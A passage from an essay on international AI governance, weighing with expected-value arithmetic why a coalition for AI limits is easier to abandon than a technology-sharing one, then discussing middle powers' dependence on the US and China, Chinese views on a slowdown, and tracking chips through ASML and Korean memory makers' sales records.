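A coalition for limits would also be easy to break up, because a country that leaves still benefits if the others succeed. Suppose limits would be worth 100 to a country, and the coalition has a 60 percent chance of winning them with that country and a 50 percent chance without it. By leaving, the country loses only 10 in expected value, so it should leave if an American offer and avoiding retaliation are together worth more than that. A coalition that builds shared technology can deny it to members who leave. If the technology were also worth 100 and had the same 60 percent chance of success, a country that left would lose 60. This favours Brookings' rule that only contributors get access, but such a rule cannot work for limits, because every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it contributed.

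Countries that already rely on the United States or China face the greatest difficulty. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Such countries are unlikely to impose a slowdown that both powers oppose.

Other countries could do more if the United States and China became willing to stop. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) find in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of a slowdown but do not reject it, much like their American counterparts. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need other countries' help, especially in tracking chips. ASML's records of where it has delivered its machines, and Korean memory makers' records of who buys their chips, could help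 inspectors find an undeclared chip plant or data centre.
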